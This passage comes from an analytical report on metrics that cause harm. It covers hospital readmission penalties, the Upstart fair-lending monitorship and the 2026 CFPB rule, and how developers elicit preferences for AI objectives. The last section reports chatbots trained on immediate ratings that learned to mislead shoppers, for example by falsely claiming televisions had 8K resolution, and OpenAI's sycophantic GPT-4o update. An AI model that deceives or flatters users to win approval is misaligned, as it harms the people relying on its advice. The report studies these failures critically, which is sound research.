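Concern grew after Gupta and colleagues studied heart failure patients at hospitals in a voluntary registry. They found that deaths after discharge rose around the time the programme took effect. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, objected that these hospitals may not be typical. They examined 1.7 million hospital stays for heart attacks, 4 million for heart failure and 3.5 million for pneumonia among people aged 65 and over in traditional Medicare from 2006 to 2014.

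Readmissions clearly fell in response to the programme. For heart failure, the readmission rate was flat until the announcement and then fell by 0.085 percentage points a month. Deaths within 30 days of discharge rose over the whole period, from 7.4% to 9.2% for heart failure and from 7.6% to 8.6% for pneumonia. But the increase for heart failure began in 2007, about three years before the announcement, and the increase for pneumonia had already begun when the data start. Khera and colleagues found no statistically significant change in either trend when the government announced the programme or introduced the penalties. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, a nonpartisan agency that advises Congress, also found no link between the programme and deaths for any of the three conditions.

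The results are less worrying when deaths in hospital are included. For heart failure, the in-hospital death rate fell from 4.3% to 3.5%, so some patients who would once have died in hospital may have lived long enough to die at home. After adjusting for how sick patients were, Khera and colleagues found that total deaths, in hospital or within 30 days of leaving, fell for all three conditions.

Their results still don't rule out a harmful effect. Before the announcement, the death rate after discharge for heart failure was rising by 0.004 percentage points a month, and afterwards by 0.010. The change of 0.006 could be due to chance, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.002 to a rise of 0.015. Over the 30 months between the announcement and the penalties, a change of 0.006 a month adds up to 0.18 percentage points. With roughly 440,000 heart failure stays a year, that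 is about 800 more deaths a year by the end of the period. A change of 0.015 would mean about 2,000.

One result also counts somewhat against the conclusion that nothing changed. Deaths in hospital from heart failure had been falling by 0.014 percentage points a month, but the decline almost stopped after the announcement. Khera and colleagues list this slowdown as statistically significant in their table. The same happened for heart attacks. The programme isn't an obvious cause, since the decline resumed at its old speed once the penalties began, when hospitals had more reason to change their behaviour. The combined measure of deaths in and after hospital also showed no such slowdown. The change still needs an explanation, but the researchers don't discuss it.

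Two of them, Sharon-Lise Normand and Zhenqiu Lin, had also helped develop a measure of heart failure readmissions for judging hospitals. That is a good reason for other researchers to check the result, although the commission's similar finding supports it.

Other studies have found signs of harm. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* compared death rates during the penalty period with projections from earlier years. Among White patients with heart failure, the death rate was 0.67 percentage points higher than projected, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. Among Black patients, the difference was 0.30 points and could easily be due to chance. Death rates from pneumonia were close to the projections for both groups.

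If hospitals were harming people by refusing to readmit them, deaths should have risen most where readmissions fell most. But heart failure readmissions fell more among Black patients, whose deaths did not clearly rise. This is only weak evidence against such harm, because the difference between the two groups' death rates could be due to chance.

*Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States*, a review of the evidence, describes another study that found harm. De Lancer Julnes and Choi examined 124,287 records of Medicare patients with heart failure and found that deaths rose significantly in the penalty phase, while readmissions fell. Researchers disagree partly about what would have happened without the programme. Those who think the rise in deaths that began in 2007 would have continued will attribute fewer deaths to the penalties than those who think it would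 have levelled off.

The programme's supporters and critics may share the same values but disagree about how many deaths it caused. In Khera and colleagues' data, heart failure readmissions fell by about 2.5 percentage points in the 30 months after the announcement. If the programme had also caused the 0.18-point rise in deaths, it would have prevented about 14 readmissions for each additional death. Few people would accept that trade-off, so an official who supports the programme probably believes that it caused few or no deaths.

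Officials kept the metric, and hospitals still faced penalties for excess readmissions in 2026. This was defensible given the mixed evidence, but officials could keep the programme and still address the possible harm. Medicare already publishes hospitals' death rates within 30 days of admission, so it could give deaths more weight whenever it rewards a fall in readmissions.

### Why the responses differed

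The strength of the evidence doesn't explain these responses well. The manufacturer of the care-management algorithm confirmed the disparity in millions of patients, but there is no public sign that it changed the product. The antibiotic deadline lost official support even though the evidence against it was less precise.

| Metric | Evidence of harm | Available alternative | Main obstacle to change | Response |
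|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | Strong, and confirmed by the manufacturer | A new label that worked in a test | A commercial product whose buyers may want to predict costs | No public evidence of a change |
| Antibiotics within four hours | Reports of misdiagnosis, with little evidence for the exact deadline | A longer limit or no limit | Small, since hospitals could still treat patients quickly | Relaxed, then abandoned |
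| Death rates after heart procedures | Reports that doctors avoided very sick patients | Leaving out patients in shock | Small, since the rest of the report could stay | Adjusted |
| Readmissions | Disputed | Giving deaths more weight | Large, since a national payment system depends on it | Kept |

A ready substitute isn't enough either, because the care-management algorithm had one that had already passed a test. The difficulty of changing the measure fits the four cases best. The Joint Commission and New York could fix their measures with a new rule and lose little, whereas replacing a cost label or payment formula affects contracts and budgets. But this judgement comes from people who already know how each case ended. Someone told that Optum had quickly replaced its label might have said it was easy to change one variable and leave the rest of the model alone.

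Other explanations fit about as well. Governments or an accrediting organisation set the three metrics whose outcomes are known, while a company sells the algorithm. Governments and accreditors may be more willing to respond, or their responses may be easier to see because hospitals need to know the rules they are judged by. Some harms were also easier to notice. Emergency doctors could see that they were giving antibiotics too early, but a doctor using the care-management software could not tell from one patient's score that it favoured White patients.

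Four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. Even if evidence, substitutes and costs were each rated only high or low, there would be eight combinations, and these cases cover at most four. All four also come from one country's health system, and they are famous because someone found a problem and people argued about it. Hospitals that notice a side effect early and quietly fix the metric, or that never notice one, rarely become case studies.

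The cases also show little about whether anyone's values changed. New facts alone can explain the three responses that are public, and nobody measured how much weight the officials gave each outcome before and after they learned of the harm.

A more informative study would start with every quality measure that Medicare or the Joint Commission introduced over, say, 20 years. One group of raters would judge the evidence that each measure caused harm and how hard it would be to change, without knowing what happened to it. Another group would record how officials responded. Researchers could then check whether officials more readily change measures rated easier to change when the evidence of harm is equally strong.

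## Lending: the Upstart monitorship and its aftermath

Upstart is a US company whose software decides who gets consumer loans and at what interest rate. A dispute over the company left a fuller public record than the hospital cases. An outside monitor spent three years testing the software for disparities and estimated what would be lost by using a fairer model. The monitor also published Upstart's reasons for refusing one of its main recommendations.

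### A complaint about colleges

Upstart launched its lending platform in 2014 with a model that considers applicants' education as well as their credit history. It hoped to find reliable borrowers among people with little credit history. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants paid more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students, even when they were otherwise similar to other applicants. Upstart disputed this. Five senators wrote to Upstart and other lenders the same month, and in July the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, sent Upstart a letter about possible discrimination. In December, the three parties appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there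 an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*

Upstart had changed its model before the testing began. According to the monitor's final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average scores on the SAT and ACT admissions tests to grouping them by graduates' average income. It also adjusted the income figures for minority-serving institutions, which it defined as colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group.

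Suppose graduates earn an average of $40,000 at minority-serving institutions and $50,000 elsewhere. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above the average for its group. After the adjustment, the model treats it like a college outside that group whose graduates earn $55,000.

About two weeks after the two organisations sent their letter, Upstart presented them with the switch to graduate income. It may have come to see admissions scores as unfair, or it may have wanted to avoid a lawsuit.

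### When a disparity breaks the law

At the time, regulators read US lending law as prohibiting two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification, even if nobody intends it. The monitor tested for disparate impact in three steps:

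1. Does the model disproportionately harm a protected group?
2. If so, does the model serve a legitimate business need?
3. If it does, is there a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves the same need with a smaller disparity?

For approvals, the first step uses the adverse impact ratio, which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 44 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants, the ratio is 44/50, or 0.88. The monitor looked for alternatives if a ratio was below 0.90 and unlikely to be due to chance. That threshold is stricter than the 0.80 in a common rule of thumb from employment law, which this lender would pass.

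A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, because it doesn't adjust for how likely people are to repay. The monitor left out this adjustment on purpose, since even a legitimate measure of creditworthiness may have a fairer substitute. The ratio also depends on who applies. A lender that advertises only to Black people with excellent credit could have a ratio near 1 while most Black borrowers never see its offers. A lender that attracts a wider range of applicants might have a lower ratio but approve more Black borrowers.

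The monitor found that Upstart's ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in both early 2021 and early 2022, but it didn't publish the figures. It found no evidence that any single variable stood in for race. Some groups, including Black applicants, also faced higher interest rates, but these gaps were too small to meet the monitor's threshold for concern. The parties' joint announcement, published by Upstart (2024), overstates this result by saying that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities".

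Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations. It now uses the 0.90 threshold and looks for alternatives when it finds a large disparity, and it has improved the tests it runs before each model update. It also accepted that an alternative must not create a large new disparity for another group. Its newest search technique uses a second model to detect disparities and help reduce them during training. Because of the operating costs, Upstart reserves this technique mainly for ratios below 0.80 and generally uses an older method between 0.80 and 0.90.

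Upstart refused the monitor's recommendation about the third step. The monitor wanted Upstart to accept a fairer but slightly less accurate model, as long as the loss in accuracy was within the normal uncertainty about the existing model's performance.

### Two tests of the same model

The disagreement is easiest to see with invented numbers. Upstart estimates accuracy by splitting its past loans into equal parts, called folds. It trains a model on all but one fold, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this until it has used every fold as a test. Suppose the existing model, or baseline, and a fairer alternative get these accuracy scores, where higher is better:

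| Fold | Baseline | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.672 | 0.667 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.686 | 0.683 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.714 | 0.710 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.728 | 0.722 | 0.006 |
| Average | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.005 |

The monitor's test starts with the uncertainty in the baseline's average. The baseline's scores vary widely between folds, so its average has a standard error of about 0.010, which gives an interval from 0.690 to 0.710. If Upstart repeated the exercise with similar loans, the average would fall in this interval about 68% of the time. The monitor accepts the alternative because its 0.695 is inside the interval.

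Upstart compares the models directly. The alternative is less accurate on every fold, by an average of 0.005 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.007). Because the interval excludes zero, Upstart concludes that the difference is real and rejects the alternative.

Both calculations are correct. Some folds contain loans that are hard to predict, which lowers both models' scores. Upstart's test subtracts one score from the other, which removes most of this noise and makes the test much better at detecting a small loss of accuracy. The monitor's test compares the size of the loss with the uncertainty that Upstart already accepts when it launches a model.

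Neither test measures how much a loss of 0.005 would matter to the business. With enough data, Upstart's test would reject an alternative for a loss of 0.0001. The monitor's interval also shrinks with more data. It extended 10 points on each side, on a confidential measure of prediction error, but would have extended about 5 points if the monitor had used 15 folds instead of 5. It seems odd for the number of folds to determine how much accuracy a lender should give up for fairness.

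Some lenders avoid this problem by deciding in advance how large a drop in performance they will accept. For example, a lender may keep using a model as long as its performance on newer loans is no more than 5% worse than it was during development. It can then apply the same 5% limit to fairer alternatives. A lender that tolerates a drop of that size in its current model has little basis for rejecting a fairer model over the same drop.

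Both tests also differ from the invented lender's formula, which has a fixed exchange rate and so takes into account the size of the changes in both accuracy and disparity. Under Upstart's test, fairness matters only if the alternative is at least as accurate. Under the monitor's test, an alternative that scores 0.695 passes whether it raises the adverse impact ratio from 0.85 to 0.86 or to 0.99, provided that the improvement isn't due to chance. One that scores 0.689 fails no matter how much it reduces the disparity.

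### The case for each side

Upstart depends on banks and investors to fund its loans. These partners bear most of the loss if borrowers default or repay early more often than the model predicts, and they can take their money elsewhere. The monitor's third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), gives this concern some support, estimating that Model 2, the alternative the monitor favoured, would reduce partners' expected profit by about 3.6% and their annual return by 0.45 percentage points. Upstart itself would have earned more in fees because more borrowers would have accepted loans, so a desire for quick fee income can't explain why it refused Model 2.

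Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, also told American Banker that regulators have given no sign that they are comfortable with less accurate predictions of default. Borrowers who can't repay suffer too. Upstart says its own approach can substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor didn't verify this.

The best argument from Relman Colfax, the monitor, is that the search for fairer models would be almost pointless if they had to match the baseline's accuracy. Developers train the baseline to score as high as possible on a particular measure of accuracy, so a fairer model will usually score a little lower. A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy can run an elaborate search before every update and never change its model. The monitor warns that such testing could become "window-dressing".

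A small advantage on past loans may also disappear on new ones. The monitor trained a baseline and a fairer model on loans made before December 2018. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better than the baseline on two of five subsets. The evidence is limited because the monitor used a simplified version of Upstart's model and tested only one later quarter. It also used data from after 2018 to decide which variables the fairer model should drop, which may have affected the result.

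Model 2 was also about as good as the real baseline at predicting default, so most of its extra error probably came from mispredicting early repayment. Early repayment costs investors interest but doesn't mean borrowers are getting loans they can't afford.

Upstart's test is the better way to find out whether one model is less accurate than another. But the legal question under the regulation at the time was whether a less discriminatory method could "reasonably" achieve the business need "as well", and the word "reasonably" suggests some tolerance for small losses. The monitor acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart, and no court has decided the question in a comparable case.

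### How much does a fairer credit model cost?

The monitor's estimates are unusually concrete. It looked for alternatives by retraining Upstart's model many times with different sets of variables and training settings, then compared the two most promising versions with the baseline.

| Change from the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
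| Partners' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Model 4 would have brought the adverse impact ratio for every group to at least 0.90. But its error was outside the monitor's 10-point interval, so the monitor didn't recommend it. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced its baseline before the analysis was finished. The monitor then asked Upstart to apply the test to future models.

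These figures suggest that further improvements cost more. Moving from the baseline to Model 2 costs partners about 1% of their profit for each 1% increase in accepted loans, while moving from Model 2 to Model 4 costs about 1.3%. However, the monitor kept the adverse impact ratios confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much profit partners would lose for each reduction in the disparity. Outsiders would need that figure to judge whether Upstart's refusal was reasonable.

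The profit estimates are probably too pessimistic about the alternatives, because they assume the baseline's predictions are exactly right. In a check on loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted too many defaults, Model 4 by the smallest margin. A lender loses profit when it rejects people who would have repaid, but nobody can measure this loss directly because rejected applicants never get a loan from that lender.

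Companies that sell AI lending software report much better results. Upstart told American Banker that its model approves 116% more Black applicants than a traditional model does, at interest rates that are 36% lower. If the figures are right, traditional models fall well short of the Pareto frontier. But Upstart has an interest in these figures, which don't show that it could make its own model fairer without reducing performance. The monitor writes that some drop is common in its experience, although a growing body of research suggests that it may not be inevitable.

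Accuracy can also differ between groups, which makes the adverse impact ratio a risky target on its own. *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) distinguishes equal outcomes, such as equal approval rates, from equal validity, predicting repayment equally well for each group. Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants. It could raise its ratio from 0.80 to 1 by approving ten of the rejected Black applicants at random. But if 40% of rejected applicants would default, about four of the ten would get loans they can't repay.

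Better data about Black applicants might help the lender find ten who would repay, but it might also show that some of the 40 it already approves are bad risks, which would widen the approval gap. Caro and colleagues simulate a lender to show that more accurate predictions and a smaller approval gap can conflict, and they want regulators to weigh both. Upstart checks whether its model overpredicts default for protected groups. But the monitor never tested whether Model 2 would make predictions less accurate for some groups, so the case for Model 2 was incomplete.

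### The rule of April 2026

Two years after the monitorship ended, the federal government withdrew its support for the legal theory behind it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, published the rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) on 22 April, and it took effect on 21 July. The rule removes disparate-impact liability, or the "effects test", from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The regulation had included the test since 1977.

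The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. The CFPB finds that the act lacks the language about effects found in other civil rights laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims. It also worries that fear of liability could lead lenders to consider race when they design their policies, or discourage them from trying new methods. Opponents of the rule cite a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

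The CFPB didn't estimate how much the change would reduce access to credit. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, the CFPB expects the change to lower lenders' compliance costs and legal risk but lacks the data to quantify these effects. The CFPB acknowledges that some consumers may find it harder to get credit.

In 2023, an official at the same agency had called rigorous searches for less discriminatory alternatives "a critical component" of complying with fair lending law. The act hadn't changed since then, but in April 2025 the president had ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The reversal therefore doesn't show that anyone at the CFPB changed their mind about the trade-off, since an organisation can also revalue a metric when different people give the instructions.

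Lenders still have other legal reasons to look for disparities. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, describes what remains:

- **Intentional discrimination** is still illegal under the federal act. This includes using a neutral criterion as a proxy for race in order to disadvantage people.
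- **Housing loans** come under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, home equity loans and loans for home improvements. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under this act in 2015. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on such claims, but a repeal would not overturn the court's decision.
- **State laws** may allow disparate-impact claims over other loans, such as car loans and personal loans. The analysis describes the laws of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as strong. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there.

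Two lawsuits seek to overturn all or part of the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, whose lawyers include Relman Colfax, sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Legal Defense Fund, which had helped set up the monitorship, and the National Consumer Law Center represent them. Both cases appear undecided. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the act.

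### Separating a lender's values from its legal risk

When the law penalises a disparity, a lender may reduce it without caring about it. The invented lender's formula can show this if legal risk grows with the gap in approvals:

score = accuracy − (*w* + *l*) × gap

Let *w* be the weight the lender itself gives to the gap, and *l* the legal risk it attaches to each point of the gap. The lender chooses model B, which is less accurate but has a smaller gap, when *w* + *l* is above 0.2. A lender with a *w* of 0.1 and an *l* of 0.15 therefore chooses B. If a new rule cuts *l* to 0.05, the total falls to 0.15 and the lender goes back to model A. Its values and its information about the two models are the same as before, so its return to A is neither a weight change nor a belief change about the trade-off.

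Upstart's behaviour is hard to interpret for the same reason. It paid for the monitor, shared its data and adopted a stricter threshold than the usual 0.80, which suggests that it cared about more than minimal compliance. But these steps could also protect it from lawsuits, which seemed to worry the managers in Cowgill and colleagues' experiments too. Upstart refused the one change that would clearly have cost its investors money, when no court or regulator had settled how much accuracy a lender must give up. It may have cared little about the approval gap, or it may have cared but feared losing the investors who fund its loans.

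The monitor's position doesn't reveal its values either. The monitor defended its interval mainly by predicting what a court would probably accept, and it chose the 68% interval over the wider 95% one because Upstart would find the narrower interval harder to argue against. A civil rights lawyer might privately think a much larger loss of accuracy was worth accepting for a fairer model. The lay people in Luo and colleagues' credit study who wanted strict limits on unfairness, though, had no reason to think about courts.

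Researchers could use the 2026 rule to separate the two motives, because it reduced legal risk for some loans more than for others. They could compare personal loans in states that have their own disparate-impact laws with those in states that don't. Suppose the average adverse impact ratio starts at 0.91 in both groups. If it falls to 0.86 in states without such laws and to 0.90 in states with them, the loss of federal liability probably explains about 0.04 of the 0.05 fall in the states without them. If the ratio stays at 0.91 in both groups, lenders may care about the gap for its own sake.

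But lenders may also be waiting for the courts to rule, or expecting a future government to restore the old rule. A lender that uses one model nationwide might keep the fairer version everywhere to satisfy a few strict states. And some lenders may have relaxed their standards after the president's order in April 2025, well before the rule took effect, so the study would need to start earlier.

The lack of data is a bigger obstacle. Mortgage lenders have to report individual loans along with the borrower's race, but no similar public database exists for personal loans. Upstart, the monitor and the two advocacy organisations jointly asked for one in 2024. The CFPB has since reduced the information it will collect about small-business loans. According to its *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued on 1 May 2026 dropped the requirements to report prices and reasons for denial. For personal loans, researchers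 may have to rely on lenders that volunteer their data, and those lenders probably care more than most about how their models treat different groups.

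## Eliciting preferences for use as AI objectives

AI developers infer what people want from their choices, and then train a system to pursue it. But choices can be a poor guide to values. A lender's choices are, for example, partly because it may worry more about lawsuits than about fairness. And if people chose without knowing about a trade-off, the system can end up with an objective they would reject.

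### From choices to a reward model

Many chatbots learn people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process. Developers first train a model on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and developers use the raters' choices to train a reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

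The reward model usually uses the same logit formula as a choice experiment. If answer X scores one point more than answer Y, the formula predicts that 73% of raters will prefer X. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and use the same comparisons to adjust the chatbot directly.

Suppose the invented lender wants an AI system to choose its lending models, and asks raters to compare models A and B. The raters see each model's accuracy but not its approval gap, so they assume the gaps are equal. Each rater has a *w* of 0.3 and would choose B if she saw the gaps, but without them they all choose A. The developer knows the gaps and fits the formula score = accuracy − *w* × gap to these choices. Model A scores higher than B only if *w* is below 0.2, so the fitted weight is below 0.2 and the system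 keeps choosing A.

Having the raters compare more models makes the error worse. They always pick the more accurate model, whatever its gap, so the fitted weight on the gap approaches zero. The system may then search for better lending models and find model C, which none of the raters has seen.

| Lending model | Accuracy | Approval gap | Score at a fitted weight of 0 | Score at the raters' own weight of 0.3 |
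|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 90 | 84 |
| B | 87 | 5 | 87 | 85.5 |
| C | 91 | 40 | 91 | 79 |

By the raters' own standard, C is 5 points worse than A and 6.5 points worse than B. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, because they would make the same mistake. Developers often test how well a reward model predicts choices it wasn't trained on. This model would pass, because new raters who can't see the gaps would also choose by accuracy.

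### Feedback after the consequences

Liang and colleagues showed that a similar error can teach a chatbot to mislead people. They trained small language models to advise shoppers, each of whom had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the details of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. Some chatbots learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and others from ratings given after a simulation of what happened next, in which the shopper might discover that the television wasn't 8K. During training, another language model played the shoppers and gave the ratings.

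The researchers also measured the shoppers' actual performance. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. A shopper who got the feature scored the price of the cheapest suitable television divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest one cost $400 would score 0.8.

As the chatbots trained on immediate ratings, the shoppers' satisfaction rose while their true scores fell. In one example, the chatbot told a shopper that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while a chatbot trained with hindsight told the truth.

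The researchers then tested two of the finished chatbots on 200 people. Each participant talked to one chatbot, decided whether to buy something and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their requirement and could return it. Afterward, everyone gave a second rating.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
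| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, so a developer who relied on them would have no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. Because participants' requirements stayed the same throughout, the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 clearly reflects a change in their beliefs. But the second rating did not capture any harm to shoppers who had wrongly rejected a good product, since people who bought nothing were given no new information.

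Liang and colleagues explain the result by pointing out that an immediate rating depends on what the shopper expects to happen. A chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating, but it can't change a simulated outcome if the simulator doesn't see the conversation. An inaccurate simulator makes the ratings less informative, but it doesn't reward the chatbot for misleading people.

This kind of hindsight would not have exposed the lender's hidden trade-off. A rater who learns that a borrower repaid her loan still doesn't know that approval rates differ by 20 points. The developer has to show raters results for whole groups to reveal a disparity.

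### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

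Giving a useful signal more weight can change which answer scores higher. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 6 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The candid answer wins by 7.6 to 6.6 if approval makes up 20% of the total, but the flattering one wins by 7.5 to 7 if approval makes up 50%.

Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judged the update partly by those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem. It later called its decision to release the update "the wrong call". The release was complete on 25 April, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

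The company then promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to the judgement of people who try the model themselves.
- It would let some users try new versions early and give feedback before launch.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't say it would stop using thumbs-up ratings, so it adjusted its metric rather than replacing it. Because its published guidelines for the model already discouraged sycophancy, the company seems to have learned that approval was a worse guide than it had thought, rather than to have started caring more about honesty. Outsiders can't check how much of the problem came from the ratings,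 because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

*Position* (2026), a paper on designing language models for people's well-being, argues that ratings from a single session favour answers that feel supportive at the time, even when a person would benefit more from disagreement. Long-term satisfaction should be a better target, but it has a similar weakness, because waiting longer helps only if the person eventually finds out that the advice was bad.

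### Asking again later

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their everyday chatbot conversations and then rate them again later. Eight participants installed a browser extension that asked them to rate conversations on subjects such as homework, shopping and travel. When a related email later arrived, the extension showed them the conversation and asked for another rating. In two weeks, the researchers collected 71 pairs of ratings, made an average of 44 hours apart.

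Participants lowered their trust rating 32 times and raised it 8 times (p = 0.045). Some lowered it after discovering a mistake. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT described, then learned that it had been repealed. But another raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject.

The evidence is thin. All 29 clarity ratings that changed went down, but the p-value was 0.068, presumably because the test compared a handful of participants rather than 71 independent ratings. An email on the same subject also doesn't prove that the person had acted on the advice. The study had no comparison group that gave second ratings without a related event, and one participant said that the repeated questions themselves had made her more critical of flattering answers.

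A larger study, *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested disclosure more directly, using adverts in chatbots' answers. It used 258 conversations, with an advert placed before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. The advert was labelled "Sponsored" in one condition and unlabelled in the other, where it could pass for part of the advice. People compared the four positions in pairs and answered six questions about each pair, producing 18,576 judgements.

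When adverts were labelled, people preferred them closer to the end of the answer. A chatbot trained on the unlabelled comparisons would therefore learn to put adverts where people like them less once they know they are adverts. The preferences were highly reproducible in both conditions when the researchers split the conversations into random halves, so collecting more unlabelled comparisons would only have confirmed the uninformed preference.

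Replacing people with AI judges wouldn't solve this problem. Ai and colleagues tested eight leading language models, and even the most consistent ones reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two versions swapped places. The models' position biases also differed systematically from people's.

### Searching for a person's weights

Once raters can see a trade-off, a developer still has to find out how much they care about it. Asking them to list their priorities may not be enough. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that people's stated priorities for AI answers didn't detectably help predict how much weight they gave to an answer's length. Length influenced their choices most, but the survey had no question about it. Comments about length in participants' own words were more informative.

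Metric elicitation finds the weights from a small number of well-chosen comparisons. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method with the example of a doctor who needs a tool for diagnosing cancer. The doctor compares pairs of tools by their numbers of correct diagnoses, missed cancers and false alarms. The method uses her choices to estimate how bad she thinks each kind of mistake is. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm, for instance, the best tool flags every patient whose risk is above 10%.

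The method finds the weights by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values. Suppose a lender's employee has a *w* of 0.3, but the developer knows only that it lies between 0 and 1. Each question offers the employee a more accurate model whose gap is 10 points wider.

| Extra accuracy | Break-even weight | Her choice | Her *w* must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.5 | Smaller error rate | 0 and 0.5 |
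| 2.5 points | 0.25 | Smaller gap | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3.75 points | 0.375 | Smaller error rate | 0.25 and 0.375 |

Ten such questions would narrow the range to about 0.001. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can manage with substantially fewer questions as the required precision increases. Their method also shows people only combinations of errors that a real classifier could achieve, so nobody has to judge an impossible one.

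Later work has made the method more useful for hidden trade-offs. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) extends it to differences between groups, and *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) adds other costs and rewards of using a classifier. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) presents each tool's results to people without technical training as a flow chart and a bar chart, with numbers out of 100. Tests on people remain small. The 2020 paper describes a preliminary study with ten participants that checked whether the recovered weights predicted their answers to new, random questions.

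Metric elicitation can't measure how much people care about something the comparison leaves out. If the doctor sees only total errors, she can't express a preference about how those errors are divided between men and women. The method also assumes that she already has a stable set of weights, which the evidence on constructed preferences makes doubtful. And a binary search soon reaches questions where the two options seem almost equally good, which people answer least consistently.

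### Answers that change without new facts

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured this inconsistency by asking people which of two patients should get a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed responses from 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details reordered.

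In one difficult case, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years and could work longer hours, but had waited three years and had no dependents. Participants gave their own more common answer 86% of the time in this case, and at least 99% of the time on three easy questions. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer.

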